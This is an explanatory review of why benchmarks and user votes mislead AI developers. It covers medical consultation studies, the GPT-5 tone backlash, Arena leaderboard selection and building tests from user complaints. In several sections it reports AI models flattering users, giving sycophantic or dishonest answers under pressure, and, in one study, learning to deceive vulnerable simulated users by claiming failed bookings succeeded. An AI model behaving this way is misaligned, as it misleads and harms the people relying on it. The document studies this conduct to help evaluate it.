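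Models given the full text of a scenario named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose correctly in fewer than 44.2%. The control group, who mostly used search engines or trusted websites, were better at naming a condition and about equally good at choosing what to do.

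Information was lost at two points in the conversations. First, a relevant condition came up in only 66 to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, partly because participants left out symptoms; 16 of 30 sampled conversations began with incomplete information. Second, many participants left the correct suggestion out of their own answers. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and participants had no reliable way to pick the right one.

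The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Medical benchmarks did not predict these failures. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded in the matching scenario. A language model playing the patient was also a poor substitute for the human participants. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and they did poorly in different scenarios than real people did.

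Unlike someone talking to SmolLM3, the participants could not notice the fault. The researchers found it by comparing the participants' decisions with the doctors' answers, and thumbs ratings would probably not have revealed it.

The study is limited because its participants were acting out scenarios and were not ill, and because it took place in 2024 with models that are now old. Later evidence suggests that better design can recover some of the lost information. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app to five versions of a chat agent built on Google's Gemini. One version let users lead the conversation, as most chat products do. The other four asked follow-up questions before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, and were about 28% more accurate on average.

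Breda and colleagues checked the agents' answers against diagnoses that participants reported receiving from a health professional. They counted an answer as correct if any of the agent's top five suggestions matched. Their result therefore shows that a model can get more information out of people, but not that people will pick the right suggestion from the list.

### A change of tone

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it stressed better results on software engineering benchmarks and fewer invented facts in its demonstrations, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). OpenAI also made GPT-5 the only option for ChatGPT users who had preferred GPT-4o or another older model. The Reddit forum r/ChatGPT filled with complaints almost immediately. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer missed GPT-4o's warmth and said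 it had helped them through anxiety and depression. Other users complained about broken workflows or suspected that ChatGPT was sending their questions to weaker models.

Three days after GPT-5's launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would bring GPT-4o back. He called it a mistake to suddenly remove models that people depended on. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* reported that OpenAI then made GPT-5 warmer because users had found it too formal. GPT-5 began to use phrases like "good question" more often. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*, internal tests showed no increase in flattery, the problem that had forced OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in April. Some users disliked the warmer version too. In November, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) announced another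 change to make the model warmer, saying users had made clear that a model should be enjoyable to talk to as well as smart.

Coding benchmarks and most blind comparisons could not have predicted this reaction, because few of them contain the conversations that mattered most to the people complaining. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found complaints about GPT-5 in 27.2% of the forum's posts from the period of the backlash. At least 30.5% of those complaints involved emotional engagement, such as using ChatGPT for companionship or therapy, which an earlier study had put at only 1.8% of ChatGPT use. Such use is therefore much less common than the forum suggests, but the posts may still give a fair picture of how much the change hurt the people concerned.

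It is debatable whether GPT-5's tone was a fault. Someone who wants help with a spreadsheet may prefer a formal answer, and a company may have good reasons to make a model less eager to please. The clearer mistake was removing the old model without warning.

### What a better benchmark could have caught

Several of these faults reveal gaps in particular test suites, not a weakness of benchmarks in general. A few dozen prompts that assign a character in the system prompt, with an LLM judge to check the answers, would have exposed the SmolLM3 bug. Hugging Face built an automatic test for another fault, the model's failure to turn on its reasoning mode after the first turn of a conversation. A broader suite revealed the harm from Claude Code's length limit within four days of launch, and *Humanity's First Exam*, which measures inconsistency, is itself a benchmark.

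Better tests could also have helped catch the server bugs. Anthropic could have sent the same questions to the live service throughout the day, on each type of hardware, and checked every answer for stray characters. The test would have had to examine intermediate steps as well as final results, because Claude's ability to recover from errors helped hide the problem.

But a developer has to know what to test for. Nobody would think to leave a coding session idle for an hour and then check the model's memory on each later turn unless they already suspected a bug there. Even Kelly and colleagues began by collecting failures that people had shared on X and Reddit after model releases, and used them to decide which skills to cover. People who use a model for their own purposes try far more combinations of requests and settings than a benchmark's designers could list. Developers can turn their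 complaints into automatic tests to keep the same faults from returning.

The medical failures are harder to turn into a benchmark. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that medical tests usually begin after someone has put the patient's problem into words. Doctors do much of this work by asking questions. In a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final one in 66 cases. A benchmark could start from a vague opening message, but it would still need a realistic patient to answer the model's questions, and the simulated patients Bean and colleagues tried were not realistic enough.

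A developer can instead repeat a fixed test with real people. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 in total, which is far less than the cost of training a model. But collecting the data took almost eight weeks, so such a test could inform a launch but would be too slow for choosing between checkpoints each day.

A test can also make a model look worse than it is. Earlier researchers had reported that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's product for medical questions, underestimated the urgency of more than half of the emergencies they tested. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) examined whether such failures persisted when models received realistic patient messages and could answer freely instead of choosing from four letters. The format affected the measured failure rate, so part of the apparent fault came from the test. This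 also supports the objection, because a gap between scores and experience may disappear once the test resembles normal use.

Developers can also miss a problem with tone by measuring the wrong quality. Critics of GPT-4o's successors called them cold and robotic, which suggests a test of empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) assessed several generations of GPT models and found that empathy was not what had changed. A developer relying on an empathy score could therefore have concluded that users had nothing to complain about. Users may have been reacting to something else, such as formality or the loss of a familiar style, and the developer would have to talk to them to find out.

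### Complaints without a change in the model

Users can also be wrong about the model, or unhappy about something else. Some will have become stricter, as Arena's votes suggest, and others will have bad luck. Suppose that 5% of a model's answers, at random, are disappointing. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users when GPT-5 launched. If each asked three questions, about 87,500 people would get three disappointing answers in a row. Many of them might reasonably conclude that the model had got worse, and a few thousand posts would be enough to fill a forum.

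Many complaints are about the company or the product. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted posts from Keep4o, a campaign to preserve GPT-4o, by subject. About 15% were about people's experiences with the model, and another 15% were about OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company. On r/ChatGPT, 7.6% of posts during the GPT-5 backlash were about lost, deleted or missing conversations. Changing the model's training would not have helped with the complaints about OpenAI or the missing conversations.

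A single post can mix several kinds of complaint. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts around model releases, paraphrases a user who found GPT-4o's comments on fiction sharp and said GPT-5 had pretended to read a story. The claim that GPT-5 pretended is about accuracy, and a developer could check it. Another user complained that ChatGPT ignored their choice of model, which is a product fault. A third said GPT-5.1 had been returning nonsense within seconds all day, which could mean a server fault, a change in settings or a few unlucky answers.

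Counting posts doesn't resolve this, because there are often few of them. In the study's shortest time window, only 24 posts came before the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, so one extra post could change a topic's share by about four percentage points.

Users can also be right about a decline but wrong about the cause. During the 2025 incident, Anthropic denied that it ever lowers quality because of high demand and attributed the problems entirely to bugs. The Claude Code complaints were also accurate, though they first looked like normal variation. Sorting them by product could have narrowed the search, since a fault in the model itself should also have affected API users.

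## Where users' ratings mislead developers

Users who complained about Claude's server bugs were right that the answers had got worse. People who vote for an answer are more easily wrong, even when they vote honestly. They may be unable to check the facts, mistake a well-presented answer for a good one, or prefer an answer that tells them they are right. Collecting more votes doesn't correct these mistakes, because most people make them in the same direction.

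### Answers that users cannot check

In early 2023, several groups trained small open models, including Vicuna, to imitate ChatGPT and reported that the results were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers and asked crowdworkers to compare the models' answers with ChatGPT's. The crowdworkers rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal or better, and the researchers were also impressed at first.

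Automatic tests, however, showed that imitation closed little or none of the gap to ChatGPT on tasks that the training examples didn't cover well, and that adding more examples lowered the models' scores on factual questions. The models had picked up ChatGPT's fluent, confident manner but not its knowledge.

An assertive tone can hide errors from raters. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had models answer in a more or less assertive tone and asked annotators to mark the errors. The annotators were more likely to miss factual errors in assertive answers. The researchers also found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive. If so, developers who train a model on people's ratings make its mistakes harder for later raters to notice.

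The models in both studies are long out of date. Newer ones make fewer factual errors, but finding the remaining errors takes more expertise, so ordinary users' ratings haven't necessarily become a better guide to accuracy.

### Length, layout and jargon

Voters in RSI Arena usually picked the longer answer, but researchers can't tell from the votes, even with style control, whether voters liked length itself. To find out, researchers have to change only the presentation of an answer.

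*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared people's choices with those of reward models on pairs of answers in which one version had more of a single feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. The reward models chose that version more than 60% of the time, and disagreed with the human majority on about 40% of pairs.

People's choices leaned slightly against length and technical words, so part of the problem arises after they vote. If good answers in the training data also tend to be long and technical, a reward model can learn to give high scores for those features. A chat model trained against that reward model will then produce longer and more technical answers than users want.

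### Answers that agree with the user

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering users instead of telling them what is true or useful. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how common it is and how people rate it. They started with 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had decided that all of these writers were in the wrong. Eleven models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, took the writer's side 51% of the time on average.

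The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight turns with a model that either took their side or didn't. The table shows how much the agreeing replies changed people's answers on a seven-point scale.

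| What participants rated | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Real dispute, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| How right they had been | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |

A developer who collected only quality ratings would have chosen the agreeing model. Its users also trusted it more and were more willing to use it again, but they were less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. When participants wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a disagreeing reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeing one.

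Friendliness doesn't explain the higher ratings. In the first experiment, half of the replies had a warm, human-like tone and half had a neutral one, and tone made no significant difference to the quality ratings. Asking users whether a model is fair probably wouldn't reveal the problem, because participants often described the agreeing models as "objective" or "honest".

The live chats are weaker evidence that people rewarded bad advice, because nobody established who had been right in the real conflicts, and some participants may have deserved the support they got. The imagined disputes avoid this problem if readers accept the forum's judgement. All three experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so they can't show whether people also prefer agreement to a balanced answer. They also measured what people intended to do, not what they did later.

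### When users and benchmarks both approve a worse model

Common benchmarks can miss some of the same changes in a model that users' ratings miss, as Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 3,667 answers from real ChatGPT conversations and instructed GPT-4o to rewrite them in a warmer style while keeping the content the same. They then fine-tuned five models, ranging from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to GPT-4o, on the rewritten answers.

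The warm models' error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical exam questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. After adjusting for differences between models and tasks, Ibrahim and colleagues estimated an average increase of 7.4 points. Their abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is hard to reconcile with that average.

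The increase was larger in conversations where people might most want warmth. The gap between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user's message also expressed sadness, and was 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer. In one example, a user who is feeling down writes that the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees.

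Scores on MMLU and GSM8K barely changed, though the smallest model lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. A developer who relied on these tests would have seen almost no sign of a problem.

Fine-tuning in any style can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on cold, direct versions of the same answers. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, which suggests that the warm style caused most of the harm. The warm answers were also shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in error rate only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Asking for warmth in the system prompt, without training, had a smaller and less consistent effect.

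People in the study confirmed that the new answers were warmer, but rating warmth is different from choosing which answer to use, so the study does not directly prove that users would approve the worse model. The mistakes appeared on question sets that developers already use, such as TriviaQA and MedQA, so a broader benchmark suite would have revealed some of them. Adding a sad remark or a wrong guess to each question would have revealed more.

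The launch of Grok 4.1 in November 2025 provides more direct evidence on users' choices. Over two weeks, xAI gave preliminary versions to a growing share of its users and compared them with the previous production model in blind tests on live traffic. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), users preferred the new versions 64.78% of the time. Grok 4.1 also ranked first on Arena with a rating of 1,483, while Grok 4 ranked 33rd.

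xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports worse results on sycophancy. The company used a test in which the user asks a question and suggests a wrong answer, for example that the missing element in sodium bicarbonate is nitrogen. Grok 4 gave a sycophantic answer 7% of the time. The figure for Grok 4.1 was 19% when it reasoned before answering and 23% when it didn't. On a test of whether models lie under pressure, the dishonesty rate rose from 43% to 49% and 46%. Meanwhile, multiple-choice scores in biology and chemistry stayed almost the same.

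Grok 4.1 shows that a model can become much more popular with voters and more sycophantic at the same time, but these numbers don't prove that people preferred it because it agreed with them. xAI had also worked on its style and personality, and reported fewer factual errors than in an earlier fast model when both could search the web. The company doesn't name the "previous production model" in its live comparison, so only the Arena ranks clearly compare the same two models as the sycophancy test. xAI's later *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) says that the company used an LLM judge during training to lower the reward for undesirable behaviour, and that sycophancy was among the harmful tendencies it tested for.

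### Llama 4 on Arena

A developer can also tune a model for the people who vote. When Meta released its Llama 4 models on April 5, 2025, it advertised an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick with a rating of 1,417 on LMArena (now Arena) in its launch post (quoted in Willison, 2025). That rating put Maverick second, but the model on the site was not the one developers could download, according to a TechCrunch report discussed in Birchtree's *Meta got tricky with LLM benchmarks*.

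LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the model's answers as consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement that Willison reproduces, LMArena promised to update its rules and said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference".

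LMArena then tested the version Meta had released. It ranked below several models that had been available for months, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. A social media post quoted in the article put it in 32nd place.

Meta had called the Arena version of Maverick "experimental", so it didn't completely hide the difference. But a developer who chose Maverick for its rating would have received a different model from the one users rated. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks, so his criticism also applied to benchmarks other than Arena.

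Arena's voters chose sincerely, and nothing suggests that LMArena miscounted. Nobody outside Meta knows everything that differed between the two models, so the difference in rank doesn't measure the effect of emoticons and formatting alone. It does show that one version of a model can be rated much higher than a closely related version.

### Choosing the best of many scores

Meta had tried many versions before the launch. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about 2 million Arena battles and collected more from the site between January and March 2025. They found 27 private variants from Meta on the main leaderboard, and 43 including the vision leaderboard. They found 10 from Google and none from academic labs. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena. They disclose this and say that their experience of submitting models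 prompted the study.

A company that tests many variants and publishes only the best score will tend to publish one that is too high, even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose it enters five copies of a model with a true rating of 1,200. With 1,000 votes each and evenly matched opponents, each measured rating has a standard error of about 11 points. The measured ratings might be 1,188, 1,195, 1,201, 1,205 and 1,213. They average about 1,200, but the company would publish 1,213, which is 13 points too high.

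The expected size of this error is the standard error multiplied by the average maximum of that many draws from a standard normal distribution. For five draws, the average maximum is 1.16, so the expected error is about 13 points.

| Identical variants tested | Expected overstatement with 1,000 votes each | With 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 5 | 13 points | 7 points |
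| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

Singh and colleagues tested this on the real site by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya Vision 8B. One received a rating of 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which received 1,059 and 1,097.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap, so their scores are consistent with each other. This is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that publishes only the higher score is exploiting ordinary noise.

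The two sides also disagree about how large the advantage is. Singh and colleagues' simulations show a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants in one passage, but about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Gains that large would require the variants' measured ratings to have standard deviations of roughly 65 and 27 points, far more than noise alone would produce. LMArena says the size of the effect depends on a variance that the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimates the bias at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, close to the 14 points in the table, which ignores ties.

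An unsigned technical critique, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that the simulation mixes up finding a variant that really is better with finding one that was lucky. Suppose a company tests ten variants whose true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, with 1,000 votes each. On average, the top score will be about 35 points above the family's average. About 27 of those points come from a real difference in how much voters like the variant, and 8 come from luck. New votes after the release will gradually remove only the 8 points that came from luck.

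LMArena's defence is convincing about luck, because its ratings become accurate as fresh votes arrive. Helping a company find its most popular variant is also a reasonable service. But the 27 points measure popularity with Arena's voters. If those voters prefer longer or more agreeable answers, testing 27 variants is an efficient way to find the one that best exploits those preferences, and fresh votes won't correct for this.

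Private testing also gives a company conversation data to train on. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models had together received about 30%. When they fine-tuned a model on different data mixtures, raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased its win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%, but did little to improve its performance on other tasks. LMArena replied that Arena-Hard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an LLM judge, so the result doesn't directly measure human votes. The objection is fair, although Arena-Hard's rankings tend to resemble Arena's.

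In its reply, LMArena promised to label a model's score provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived, if the company had tested more than 10 variants at once. Under Arena's rules from April 2026, which go further, any model first tested anonymously has a preliminary score until it collects enough votes after its release. The rules also address what happened with Llama 4, whose public version differed from the one tested. A company that wants a score just before launch must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical, and Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if it is different.

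Arena's rules still let a company test many private variants and receive the results without making them public, so a reader of the leaderboard can't tell whether a model was the company's only entry or the best of thirty. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to limit the number of private variants, for example to three at a time.

### Training on users' approval

Training on approval can create new behaviour because it strengthens whatever earned a good rating, whereas selection can only pick from variants a developer has already made. Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They had language models play users and rate their conversations, and trained other models on the ratings. The conversations included therapy-like chats, requests for advice and help with bookings.

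The trained models learned to manipulate and deceive the simulated users. In the booking task, for example, a model could earn a good rating by claiming that a failed booking had succeeded. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and target them while treating everyone else normally.

Average ratings would hardly reveal that a model manipulates a small share of its users. Suppose manipulation works on 2% of users and raises their approval from 50% to 100%. Overall approval then rises by one percentage point, which looks like a small improvement. Someone who reads the conversations of 100 randomly chosen users will see about two affected users on average, and has a 13% chance of seeing none.

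Existing benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the change. Mixing safety data into training, or using an LLM judge to filter out bad conversations, helped in some cases, but in others the models learned subtler manipulation that the judge didn't catch.

The researchers designed the users and their weaknesses, so the experiment can't show how often real feedback has this effect. Real users vary more, and many would eventually discover that a booking didn't exist. Developers also combine approval with other rewards. But training on real users' ratings has caused problems too. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down data were part of the reward for the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users.

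### The case for trusting users

People's votes still contain information that benchmarks lack, including the questions people ask. xAI's announcement includes two replies to someone who misses their cat so much that it hurts. The older model offered sympathy and asked for a favourite memory, while Grok 4.1 wrote about the quiet spots where the cat used to sleep. A fact-checker could mark little in either reply, and the grieving person is the best judge of which one helped.

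Presentation can also be part of a good answer. A correct explanation is of little use to someone who can't follow it, and a table may save a reader several minutes. The crowdworkers who liked the imitation models misjudged how much those models knew, but they correctly saw that the models followed instructions better than the base models did.

In a statement quoted by The Decoder, Arena's operators say it is "a positive thing" if testing before release helps models suit the preferences of millions of people. This is persuasive for tone, clarity and layout, which users experience directly, but much less so for advice about a drug dosage or a quarrel with a friend, where an answer can please someone and still harm them.

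A developer can check how far to trust the votes on a given topic by asking experts to grade the answers in a sample of battles without seeing which answer won. If the winning answers are also more accurate, voters are probably responding to that accuracy. If the winners are longer and more confident but no more accurate, the developer shouldn't treat a higher rating as evidence that the model knows more.

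## Turning testers' reports into repeatable tests

A team can turn a tester's complaint into a test and run it on every later checkpoint. To do this, the team collects reports, groups them, reproduces the fault, writes prompts and a scoring rule, checks that the test separates good model versions from bad ones, and adds it to the suite.

### Collecting, grouping and reproducing faults

Explicit complaints are scarce, so developers also look for signs of trouble in ordinary conversations. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) describes how OpenAI used language models to find ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse, then judge whether the model's behaviour might have been the reason. Such conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models.

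One user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data. The request was ambiguous, but without asking what the user meant or suggesting a backup, the model wrote a macro that deleted entire rows. The fault became clear only after the user ran the macro and lost the data. In another conversation, the model ended eight answers in a row with the same kind of offer instead of taking the obvious next step, though none of those answers would have looked wrong on its own.

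The models diagnosed individual conversations and then grouped similar faults, without being told which faults to look for. In their diagnoses, GPT-5 had more problems with conversational tone than GPT-4o but made fewer untrue statements, which matches what users had said in public.

A team also has to separate faults from matters of taste. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether feedback would be useful for anyone or is subjective. It also has a model revise the disputed answer, either with the user's comment or with only the conversation, and checks whether the revision resolves the issue. If the model needs the comment to fix the answer, the test's scoring rule should describe the problem, because an LLM judge might miss it too.

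To reproduce a fault, the team needs the whole conversation, the system prompt, the settings and the exact version of the model. In a talk published by AI Engineer, engineers from the software company Zapier recommend logging each session in the same format the running system uses, so that it can serve as a test later. The log should include the results of any tools, because a replay that ran the tools again could send a customer the same email twice.

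A model's answers to the same prompt vary, so the team should also run the old version again. Suppose a model fails 20% of the time on each of 100 prompts, and testers report the 20 failures they see. If the team runs the same model again on those 20 prompts, it will pass about 16 of them. A developer who compared this with the original 20 failures would think the fault was mostly fixed.

### A worked example

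Suppose a playground visitor writes, "It forgets my instructions after a few turns." In the log, the visitor began by asking for answers under 60 words. The first three answers were short, but the fifth had 140 words. Other visitors have reported similar problems with different instructions.

*MultiChallenge* (2025) calls the missing skill "instruction retention" and reports that leading models at the time followed instructions well in a single message but less well over a conversation. To test this skill, the team writes 40 conversations. Each starts with a standing instruction, followed by five ordinary requests, some of which make the model more likely to break it.

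| Standing instruction | A later request | Scoring rule for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Keep every answer under 60 words." | "Why does my boiler keep losing pressure?" | A program counts the words. |
| "I'm vegetarian. Only suggest meals I can eat." | "What can I cook for eight people on Sunday?" | An LLM judge looks for meat or fish. |
| "Answer in Spanish, even if I write in English." | "What is an insurance excess?" | A program identifies the language. |
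| "Don't use bullet points." | "What should I pack for a week of hiking?" | A program looks for list markers. |

An LLM judge also checks that each answer deals with the request, since a model could meet the word limit by writing "It depends."

The tester's explanation for a failure may be wrong, so the team adds two checks to find the cause. One puts the instruction and the last request in the same message. If the model still fails, the length of the conversation isn't the problem. The other asks the model to repeat the instruction at the end of the conversation, to distinguish forgetting it from failing to follow it. In *Can Language Models Follow Multiple Turns of Entangled Instructions?* (2025), models reproduced earlier instructions perfectly in 61% of cases and came close in most others, yet often failed to follow them.

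In a few more conversations, the user cancels the instruction halfway through, for example by writing "You can give me more detail now." A model that keeps writing 50-word answers fails the test. Without these cases, the team might fix the fault by making the model too rigid.

Next, the team needs a rule for what counts as a pass. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests how models use stored information about a user, scores conversations either by the final answer alone or by a strict rule under which one bad answer fails the whole conversation. The strict rule suits this complaint better because a user notices the first lapse. It is also demanding, since a model that follows the instruction in 95% of its answers, with each answer independent of the others, will get five in a row right only 77% of the time (0.95⁵).

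To check that the test works, the team runs it on the version that visitors complained about and on the previous release, which drew few such complaints. Suppose the previous release passes 36 of the 40 conversations and the current one passes 24. Their results differ on 14 conversations, of which the previous release passes 13 and the current one passes 1. Comparing them conversation by conversation gives a difference of 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of about ±16, so the test separates the two versions. The team also runs a deliberately broken version whose software deletes the first message. If that version passes many conversations, the test is too easy, perhaps because the model rarely uses bullet points anyway.

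The last choice is the pass mark for future versions. A mark of 36 would be too strict, because a model that succeeds in 90% of such conversations would fail 37% of the time by chance. With a mark of 33, the same model would fail only about 4% of the time, and a model with a 60% success rate would pass about 0.2% of the time.

The team then adds the test to its suite and runs it after every change, including those made for other reasons. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that teams without such tests catch problems only after release, and that fixing one failure then creates others.

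### Benchmarks built from users' questions

Complaints produce narrow tests. For a broader benchmark, developers can use the questions people ask, whether or not anyone complained about the answers.

MT-Bench, from 2023, was an early attempt to cover everyday uses of chat models. Zheng and colleagues chose eight common categories, such as writing, roleplay and coding, and wrote ten two-part questions for each rather than taking questions from users' logs. In one, the model has to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A.

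In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), Li, Chiang and colleagues selected the prompts for Arena-Hard from 200,000 real prompts on Chatbot Arena. They removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and non-English prompts, then used software to sort the rest into 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo checked each prompt for seven qualities, including specificity, complexity and the need for expert knowledge. The researchers dropped prompts with fewer than six of these qualities and topics whose prompts averaged fewer than five. They then took two prompts from each of 250 randomly chosen topics.

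When the researchers applied the same selection method to WildChat, model rankings on the 250 prompts they selected had a correlation of 0.92 with the rankings from Arena's voters, compared with 0.46 for 250 random WildChat prompts.

But the selection also favours technical work. Topics such as game development and mathematical proofs scored highly, while "Flirty Texting Strategies" scored low. Coding and debugging make up more than 57% of Arena-Hard, according to *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024). Arena-Hard contains only single-turn conversations, so it could not detect the fault in the worked example.

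Lin and colleagues tried to keep a more natural mix of tasks in WildBench. They started with about a million WildChat conversations and removed very short or long requests, toxic conversations, near-duplicates and conversations with more than five turns. To avoid relying too much on a few heavy users, they kept only the last conversation from each device. Three language models then rated the difficulty of each task, and the researchers dropped any that all three rated easy. They sampled 1,500 of the remaining tasks to match WildChat's mix, and human reviewers cut these to 1,024. Some tasks include up to four earlier turns, but the earlier answers are fixed, so a model has to continue a conversation that another model began.

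Both benchmarks use an LLM judge to compare one model's answers with another's. For Arena-Hard, the judge first writes its own solution, then rates its preference on a five-point scale. It judges each pair in both orders, because judges can favour an answer for its position. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict only 65% of the time.

WildBench compares each model with three others of different strengths. A much better answer earns one point, a slightly better one earns half a point, and worse answers lose the same amounts. The judge also receives a checklist of five to ten questions written for the task. One checklist, for an essay about the G20 summit, covers whether the essay has more than 1,200 words and refers to ancient Indian history, as the user had asked.

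Both benchmarks also correct for LLM judges' preference for long answers. Arena-Hard uses Arena's style control. Without it, telling Llama 3.1 70B to give more detail raised the model's score from 44.5 to 53.5. With it, the same instruction lowered the score from 41.7 to 39.8. WildBench uses a simpler rule, counting a slight win as a tie if the winning answer is more than 500 characters longer.

The final step is to compare the results with human votes. Li and colleagues show why correlation alone isn't enough. Among 20 leading models, MT-Bench had a rank correlation of 0.90 with Arena, but it could confidently separate only 22.6% of model pairs, compared with 87.4% for Arena-Hard.

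The paper's headline result, 98.6% agreement with human preferences, applies only when both rankings are adjusted for style and the votes are limited to hard English prompts. Without the adjustment, the rank correlation against all English votes was 0.93. The correlation also depended on the judge, falling to 0.77 with Claude 3 Opus and 0.71 with Llama 3 70B. But Lin and colleagues found that changing the judge made little difference on WildBench. Its checklists may have made the judges more consistent, though neither study tested this.

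### Copying voters' mistakes

A benchmark that agrees with voters also reproduces their biases, and WildBench's length rule is a small example. Lin and colleagues tried limits of 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 characters, as well as no limit, and chose 500 because it matched Arena's votes best. The limit therefore reflects how much extra length Arena's voters tolerate rather than how long a good answer should be. It made little difference to the match, since the correlation across 14 models was 0.976 with the 500-character limit and 0.973 without one. Readers of the leaderboard can set a lower limit if they prefer concise answers and care less about matching the votes.

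Copying voters' factual mistakes is more serious. Suppose that in 10 of 100 comparisons, voters choose a confident answer without noticing that it is wrong. A judge that catches every error can agree with them at most 90 times, while a judge that misses the same errors could agree 100 times. A developer who picks the judge with the highest agreement will pick the one that misses the errors.

WildBench closely matches the votes in RSI Arena, which raises the same concern because Huang and colleagues found that voters there usually chose the longer answer. A reference answer can help the judge catch factual errors. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer to a maths question in 14 of 20 trials without a reference solution and in 3 of 20 with one.

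### How people test models for themselves

Arena-Hard and WildBench apply the same standards to every user, but people who test models informally use their own. Itzhak, Habba and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all with technical backgrounds. Among the volunteers, 82% had tested models informally, and 86% had come across a model that felt very different from what its benchmark scores suggested. Most tried tasks from their own work or compared answers side by side. They judged answers by correctness (92%), clarity (59%) and how well the answer fitted their way of working (41%).

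The researchers also analysed 40 public comparisons of models from blogs, forums, news sites and YouTube. They concluded that people personalise a test in two ways. They choose what to ask, including the task, the background they give and how much they leave unsaid. They also choose how to judge the answer, for example by its tone, its clarity or the effort it takes to read.

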